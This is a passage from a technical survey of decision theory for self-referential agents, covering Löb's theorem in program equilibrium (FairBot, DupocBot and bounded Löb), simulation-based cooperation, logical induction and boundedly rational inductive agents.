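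So far, the skeptics have been right about the form self-improving systems would take. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems rely on tests and an archive of earlier versions, so they don't need the proof that Löb's theorem blocks. But this approach protects only against failures that the tests detect and that leave the earlier versions intact, so it does not answer Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk.

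Demski has continued to work on tiling but has lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic theorems seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. Demski also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a system as a whole than to require a proof that every action is safe. The research stream described in *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, is accordingly about when one learner with limited computing power should trust another.

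This is a good reason to stop treating the Löbian obstacle as the central problem, although the probabilistic theorems depend on assumptions that their authors find too strong. Demski still expects Löb-style reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, where a proof that depends on its own success can be useful.

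## Length-limited proofs between programs that read each other's code

A proof that depends on its own success can help both sides of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single round for them. Each program reads the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. As before, both players get 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting would always give a player 1 more than cooperating if the programs could not read each other, but here a program can make its cooperation depend on the other's code.

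The simplest way to do this is to compare texts. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots form a *program equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 term for a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different one. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switched would get at most 1. But two CliqueBots that differ only in their formatting also defect against each other.

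### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that bases its move on what the opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so the outcome is not obvious. Suppose the two are different versions of FairBot, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "version 1 cooperates with version 2" and B be the statement "version 2 cooperates with version 1".

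1. Version 1 cooperates if PA proves B, so PA ⊢ □B → A. Similarly, PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has one and B has one. So PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 give PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A and B.

Both versions find the proof they need and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. They add that the two versions can use different proof systems, provided the systems share enough axioms to carry out the argument.

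If PA is sound, FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates, so it gets a payoff of at least 1 against every opponent. Spurious proofs do not affect this result, because the sentence FairBot tries to prove is not a conditional about its own action.

FairBot acts on this guarantee without calculating an expected value, since its code contains no payoffs or probabilities. The people who submit the programs need the payoffs to see that FairBot is a good choice. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate. Two FairBots get 2 each, so they form a program equilibrium.

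### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot would search forever against a program that always defects. A version that examines only proofs of at most k symbols always halts. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Later work calls it DupocBot(k).

When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95% guessed that the proof searches would run out and both programs would defect. The usual reasoning is that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, which would not fit within any length limit. But the proof of Löb's theorem replaces this endless nesting with one sentence that refers to itself. The ordinary theorem does not establish whether the resulting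 proof has at most k symbols.

Andrew Critch gave a bounded form of the theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". Let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose that, for some k₁, the proof system proves:

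for every k > k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k].

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system proves:

for every k > k₂, p[k].

For DupocBot, f(k) is k. The condition holds because if p[k] has a proof within the limit, a DupocBot facing its copy finds it and cooperates. The theorem provides one proof that covers every k above the threshold. To get a proof for a particular k, we add a few lines that substitute its value. If the general proof has a million symbols and k is 10¹², writing k in binary adds only 40 symbols each time it appears, so the proof for that k is far shorter than k symbols. For large enough k, then, both programs find a proof and cooperate.

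The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations for long formulas.
- It can verify a proof of n symbols by another proof whose length is at most proportional to n.

The second assumption matters because a proof contains the statement it proves. If writing k took k symbols, no proof of at most k symbols could contain a statement about DupocBot(k). The fourth assumption is necessary because Löb's argument involves proofs about other proofs, which must also fit within the limit.

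Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised an early doubt about whether real programs could reach the theorem's threshold. PA's axioms also hold in structures with "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary natural number, and a threshold would be out of reach if it were one of these. The theorem as Critch and colleagues state it is unaffected, because its threshold is an ordinary natural number.

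A more serious problem became known in July 2026. According to Levine, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair, and Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

### A concrete proof system, checked in Lean

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify one proof system, S, and prove what they need about it rather than assume that it is efficient. S is PA with two added symbols, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

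The hardest part was the fourth assumption. Duclaux and colleagues replace the linear bound with a weaker one, proving that S can verify a proof of n symbols with a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. This is enough because Löb's argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. However, even (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The proofs needed for verification may be much shorter than the bound allows.

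Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean 4, building on the library by Saitou and Noguchi. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of which prove the polynomial bound. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code over about two months. Since Lean checks every proof, a reader who trusts Lean and the library needs to examine only ten definitions. An earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and described an automated pipeline that reproved 40 of the 45 results about pairs of them. The newer version covers twelve programs and settles 69 of the 78 pairs.

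The outcome for one of those pairs, DupocBot and CupodBot, had been an open problem. CupodBot(k) reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two DupocBots cooperate, even though CupodBot's rule looks more generous. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates.

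They considered arguing that the programs are mirror images and must therefore act in opposite ways. But the proof system might treat the symbols for the two actions differently, so that swapping them could turn a short proof into a long one. Duclaux and colleagues designed S to rule this out:

1. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. The swap turns either proof into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
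3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot is unexploitable.
4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every k, not just large ones, but it settles the match only for S. A system without this symmetry would need a different argument.

### Conditional rules and another spurious proof

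Critch and colleagues also define programs that search for proofs of conditionals about their own actions. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Like a satisficer, it makes the if-clause true by acting on the proof, so the opponent cooperates too and CIMCIC cannot be exploited.

DIMCID *defects* if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues gave its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong for large k:

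1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. Then there is also a short proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because the condition is provably false.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, it defects. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it defects.

The opponent's behavior plays no part in the argument, so DIMCID defects against everyone. This is the mistake from the five-and-ten problem.

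The table compares the four programs for large k. Against a program that always defects, all four defect.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against a copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Only if it proves that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot | Unless it proves that the opponent defects | Both defect | Both cooperate |
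| CIMCIC | Only if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Unless it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect | DIMCID defects alone |

### Proving that a search fails

Löb's theorem does not help when an opponent cooperates only because its own search finds nothing. CupodTrollBot(k), for example, defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s, and cooperates otherwise.

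CupodTrollBot always cooperates against DupocBot(k). DupocBot cooperates only if there is a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, both programs cooperate, and otherwise only DupocBot defects.

Duclaux and colleagues show that S cannot always prove the result of a failed search within the search's own length limit. A program could search for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. But if S could always prove the result of a failed search within the same limit, it would have a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects, and the search would have found it.

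Nine pairs remain unsettled because we don't know the length of the shortest proof in S that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. The shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but whether about n symbols are enough is an open question.

The same question affects PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, which is meant to improve on FairBot. FairBot gets only 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

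Without a length limit, PrudentBot uses PA for the first proof and PA+1 for the second. The second proof needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against a defector only when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that a search for a PA proof fails. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that uses S and a limit of k for both proofs. Whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the open question about consistency.

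### How large the limit must be

Two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough, but nobody has calculated how large that is. Duclaux and colleagues show that the threshold exists, partly by using a theorem that guarantees a proof without giving its length. Levine asks more generally how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if a system proves □P → P in k symbols.

Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, and then for a value of k above which two length-limited FairBots cooperate. A first step would be to run the searches for two particular programs in a weak proof system and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

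Until someone finds such a number, a designer cannot tell whether a given k is large enough. If k is too small, two DupocBots defect and get 1 each instead of 2. But DupocBot is unexploitable at every k, so it never gets 0.

Time is a separate problem, because going through all strings in alphabetical order is far too slow. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so both programs can check the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut works best when the programs are prepared for each other, since a proof about one program's code may not apply to another's. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and flexibility.

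### Simulating the opponent instead

A program could also determine its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if both programs do this, they keep running each other and never stop. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy, the *ε-grounded FairBot*. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

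When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies that choice. With ε = 0.01, the chain is 100 runs long on average. The method doesn't require finding a proof or calculating a threshold. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it also works against programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

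The ε-grounded FairBot has a weaker guarantee than the proof-based FairBot. A program that always defects gets 3 from the ε-grounded FairBot with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. That averages 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating if ε is below one half. But the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes gets 0, which never happens to the proof-based FairBot if its proof system is sound.

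Simulation is also harder with three players. If each program simulates both others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which gives them lower counts, and then responds to what they did. The count limits how deeply the simulations can nest, so they always end.

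Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare code can support a wide range of equilibria, requiring only that each player get at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Simulation-based programs can achieve almost the same range if they have shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs cannot achieve all of it without shared random numbers.

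The players do not have to agree on a method in advance. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that if one player submits an ε-grounded FairBot and the other a proof-based FairBot, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

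## Choosing by learned estimates when no proof is available

DupocBot defects whenever its search finds no proof, even if its opponent would almost certainly cooperate. Other proof-based agents have the same weakness. A meliorizer keeps its fallback whether the proof it needs is one symbol too long or does not exist. Proofs are often unavailable, because an action may have random results or its value may depend on a computation too long to trace.

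Suppose a ticket pays $2 if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, and an agent can have either the ticket or 15 cents. An agent that takes the action with the highest proved lower bound can't prove a lower bound above zero for the ticket, so it takes the 15 cents. It would even take one cent instead of the ticket. Most people would put the chance of a 7 at about 10%, value the ticket at 20 cents, and take it.

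Standard probability theory does not allow this 10% estimate. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The probability must therefore be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not. An agent that has not computed the digit needs a different account of why 10% is reasonable.

### Prices on mathematical sentences

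*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences.

Traders are programs that place orders to buy and sell shares each day. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A trader's holdings are valued under every labeling of sentences as true or false that makes all the proved sentences true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor under any of these labelings but can rise without limit. The market is a *logical inductor*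 if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then and gains 50 cents on every later purchase, so it exploits the market.

A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" has a proof, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. This holds even if the prover never proves or disproves either A or B.

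*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this condition leads to good estimates. If an efficient program can find a mathematical pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to exploit the market. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect the pattern. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

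Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is found. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but run for an enormous time on large inputs. The price on day n of the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, although the prover may not finish running the program on that input until much later.

Similarly, for any computable function f, the probability that a logical inductor based on PA assigns on day n to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability for the general sentence "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

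### How the market finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day, it combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and limits how much each can lose. It searches for prices at which the large trader's order for day n could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days, so the large trader cannot exploit the market. The large trader would exploit the market if any efficient trader could, so no efficient trader can.

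Suitable prices exist because each trader's order must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a share in the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents" pays $1 if its price is below 80 cents, so traders want to buy. At 80 cents or more it pays nothing, so they want to sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. Because their orders vary continuously, there must be a price at which they neither buy nor sell. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents.

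### From a price to a choice

If the price on the digit being a 7 is 10 cents, the ticket is worth 0.10 × $2 = $0.20, so the agent takes it over the sure 15 cents. If the sure payment were 25 cents, the agent would take that instead. It can make either choice long before anyone computes the digit.

Levine suggests using prices in the same way for programs that read each other's code. While still searching for a proof, a program could have graded confidence that its opponent will cooperate. This would let it act in cases where DupocBot defects, but if it cooperated at an accurate price of 95 cents, about one opponent in twenty would exploit it.

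The guarantees behind these prices apply only in the long run. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in those days. A logical inductor could therefore price the 7 at 90 cents every day for the next million days, including the day on which the agent has to choose.

We also cannot compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence P and any margin, a day after which the price of P would stay within that margin of $1 if P had a proof. We could then find out whether P has a proof by running two searches:

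1. Look for a proof of P.
2. For each margin, look for a day after the given deadline on which the price is still too low.

If P has a proof, the first search finds it. If P has no proof, its price settles below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. Together, the two searches would determine whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related complaint that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation an agent will need for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and add that it does not make decisions, because it cannot choose which sentences to reason about.

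### Actions the agent never takes

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that an agent that uses these prices to estimate the utility of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate, can fail in the five-and-ten problem. The agent faces the problem every day and gets a utility of 0.5 for taking the $5 bill and 1 for taking the $10 bill. It takes the $5 bill if its expected utility given that it takes the $5 bill is higher than given that it takes the $10 bill. It should learn to take the $10 bill, but with some logical inductors it does not.

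The expected utility given that the agent takes the 10 is a fraction. The denominator is the probability of taking the 10, and the numerator is the part of the agent's expected utility that comes from cases where it takes the 10. If the probability is 0.0001, the numerator should also be 0.0001, because taking the 10 yields a utility of 1. If the market prices the numerator at 0.00002 instead, the fraction is 0.2, and the agent takes the 5. The pricing error is only 0.00008. It has to shrink as the days pass, but the probability of taking the 10 can shrink just as fast, so the fraction may stay at 0.2.

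Traders cannot correct this by betting on what happens if the agent takes the 10. Such a bet returns everyone's money when the agent takes the 5, so traders never profit from being right or lose from being wrong. The result resembles a spurious proof, but here the agent lacks evidence about the 10 and has not proved anything misleading. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes a different design with the same difficulty, where estimates may be nonsensical for an action the agent almost certainly does not take.

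The second obstacle arises for updateless agents, which judge actions by their initial probabilities. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and an even digit counts as heads. Once the agent has computed the digit, it would have to use its probabilities from before it knew the digit. Very early probabilities are almost arbitrary, and later ones already reflect the digit. The theory has no rule for choosing which day's probabilities to use.

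### Exploration

The usual remedy for the first obstacle is exploration. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its bill on 1% of days, it keeps taking the 10 now and then. Bets about the 10 then pay out, and traders with the right view drive the estimate up to 1. Once the agent has learned to prefer the 10, exploration makes it take the 5 on one day in 200, which costs only 2.5 cents a day on average.

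Exploration only shows what happens when the agent explores, which may differ from what happens when it chooses deliberately. The troll in the repeated version of Troll Bridge exploits this difference.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) also object to making randomness a requirement of rationality. Learning algorithms that randomize usually aim to minimize *regret*, the amount by which some fixed action would have done better than the agent did. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this can mean minimizing the agent's reward. In Newcomb's problem, for example, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more if the predictions are held fixed, so an agent accumulates regret whenever it takes only one. Taking both boxes every time eliminates the regret, but the agent then receives $1,000 a round instead of $1,000,000.

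### Conditional oracles

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an attempt to get the benefit of exploration without exploring. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and is certain to take the 5 has to divide zero by zero to evaluate the 10, so its estimate can be anything. Any positive probability δ of taking the 10 removes this problem, because the expected payoff given the 10 is then 10δ/δ = 10.

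The proposal therefore uses a *conditional oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about probabilities given some event, including questions about programs that consult the oracle. For an event with probability 0, it uses the value that the estimates approach as the probability shrinks to 0. That value is 10 for the $10 bill, so the agent takes it.

A logical inductor does not behave this way, because its small errors in price can matter more as the probability shrinks. The oracle has no such errors, which is also why it is not a practical method. Even as an idealization, it has limits. The oracles in the sequence, with their slightly altered probabilities, do not describe themselves correctly, and no oracle can be allowed to settle whether a probability is exactly 0. An agent could ask whether it has probability 0 of taking an action, and take the action only if the answer is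 yes, so either answer would be wrong. The chicken rule avoids this problem because it depends on whether PA has a proof, and PA can have none.

### Agents that test promises

In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, an agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The model does not define rewards for options the agent did not take, which avoids the need to estimate them. The agent tries to do well in the current round, without regard to later ones.

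The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it and found that it fails. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward minus the promise. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

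Neither condition is very useful alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, and it could ensure that no hypothesis promises more than its estimate by always estimating 1. Together, the conditions require the agent to estimate at least as much as any reliable hypothesis promises, and to earn that much.

An "adversarial offer" has two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that could calculate everything would know the value of each option, and therefore its own choice. If it was going to take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it should take the second. If it was going to take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it should take the first. No deterministic agent can both know these values and choose the better option.

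A BRIA that faces this problem repeatedly learns to choose the first option without needing an expected value for the second. One hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 0.5. Its promise is always exactly right, so its record stays at 0, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5. Because the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average, its average reward must also approach at least 0.5. The second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the first in almost every round.

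The same reasoning gives a general theorem. Suppose that in every round some option guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ, and that an efficient program can identify both the option and Lₜ. Then in the long run a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. A BRIA therefore learns to take the 10 in the repeated five-and-ten problem and to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. This is close to choosing the option with the highest proved lower bound, except that a BRIA relies on estimates that have held up in past rounds instead of a proof.

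A BRIA can also learn the value of unpredictable options. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between a sure payment and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 gains 0.01 per test on average, if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. Its record rises, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The same holds for every promise below 0.5, so the agent learns to take the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5.

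### An auction among hypotheses

The central existence theorem states that an algorithm can produce a BRIA for any set of hypotheses that a program can list. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time. The algorithm holds an auction in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate.
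3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. For example, hypothesis number i could get 1/(n × i²) in round n.

Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and the other pays a binary digit of π. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digit loses 0.4 per test on average. If it starts with a wealth of 2, it can typically outbid 0.6 only a few times. It never stops receiving an allowance, so it will eventually be tested again.

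The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, because no hypothesis can spend money it does not have. The allowance above totals about 24 after a million rounds, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.000024 per round on average.

The agent must be at least slightly slower than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice and always recommend a different option, with a promise of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, so it could not justify rejecting it. This is another version of the evil problem, and the agent's extra running time prevents it.

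These guarantees, too, apply only in the limit, and reaching it can take impractically long. With the same allowance, if hypothesis number 1 reliably promises 0.6, hypothesis number 1,000 must save more than 0.6 to outbid it. Starting from nothing, this takes more than 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Other allowances would be faster for particular hypotheses, but a total that shrinks toward zero must be divided among infinitely many of them. The agent also has to test a hypothesis by taking the action it recommends, so the theory suits only problems in which the agent can survive its mistakes. Oesterheld and colleagues accept guarantees that hold only in the long run in exchange for a general construction, whereas bounded optimality leaves a hard search to the designer.

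Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although each considers only the current round. Regret-minimizing agents, by contrast, necessarily end up defecting. Cooperation between BRIAs is not guaranteed, however. For every pair, the theorem guarantees only that each player gets at least what it could secure against the worst opponent, which is the payoff from mutual defection.

### Trusting later estimates and later choices

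PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor has a weaker form of self-trust. In the long run, its current probability for a sentence, given that it will assign the sentence a probability above 95% on some later day, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for the sentence is low.

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem allows for paradoxes. Suppose a sentence states that its own price on a particular later day will be below 50 cents. If the price on that day is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so a logical inductor should not defer to that price. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 50%.

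An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices. A restricted theorem about later choices covers an agent that chooses between two actions each day, using a logical inductor whose traders can see its past actions. The agent's utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of actions. Later actions matter less and less, so the agent rescales utility each day to keep the difference between its current options from becoming negligible. The theorem shows that if the agent hands a fixed number of its next choices to another efficient program, the rescaled gain it expects from doing so is at most zero in the limit.

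The main assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I will choose" as from the specific action it will choose, even if another program has made some of its recent choices. An environment can break this assumption by simulating the agent and assigning utility 0 to the action it takes and 1 to the other. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I will choose" but about 0.5 from each specific action, because it can't predict which one it will take.

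The theorem also covers only programs whose actions the agent can work out in advance, which excludes the smarter successors that the Vingean principle is about. The number of choices has to stay fixed, because each further step of trust relies on another approximate equality between expectations. If the agent had to trust itself one step further every day, it might keep needing new equalities before the old ones had become accurate enough.

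Finally, because utility depends only on the sequence of actions, the model cannot represent a predictor whose forecast changes with the agent's choice, so the agent learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Like the later probabilistic tiling theorems, the result relies on assumptions that remove much of the difficulty of establishing trust.

### Whether the success carries over to decisions

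Logical induction derives many properties of good reasoning from the single condition that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. This is a weaker form of the condition in the traditional *Dutch book* argument, which defends the laws of probability by showing that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Similar arguments support parts of expected utility theory, so we might hope to get a decision theory for limited agents by weakening their conditions too.

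One objection is that the two problems are not analogous. Reasoning about unproved mathematics is roughly probability theory with limited computing power, so relaxing an argument for probability theory was sensible. But an agent that is part of its own world lacks both computing power and an account of what would happen if it acted differently, which expected utility theory assumes is available. Relaxing the theory's axioms might produce reasonable preferences over worlds that contain the agent without explaining how the agent should choose among its actions.

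Abram Demski, who favored the approach, replied that the foundations of expected utility are less secure than they look. The standard argument for maximizing expected utility assumes probabilities, while the Dutch book argument for probabilities assumes something like expected utility. An argument that justified both at once might lead to a more general theory.

BRIAs give some support to each side. Their auction closely resembles a logical inductor's market, so part of the method carries over to decisions, but it does so because the theory leaves out the rewards of untaken options. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions could also make an agent's estimates as coherent as a logical inductor's prices.
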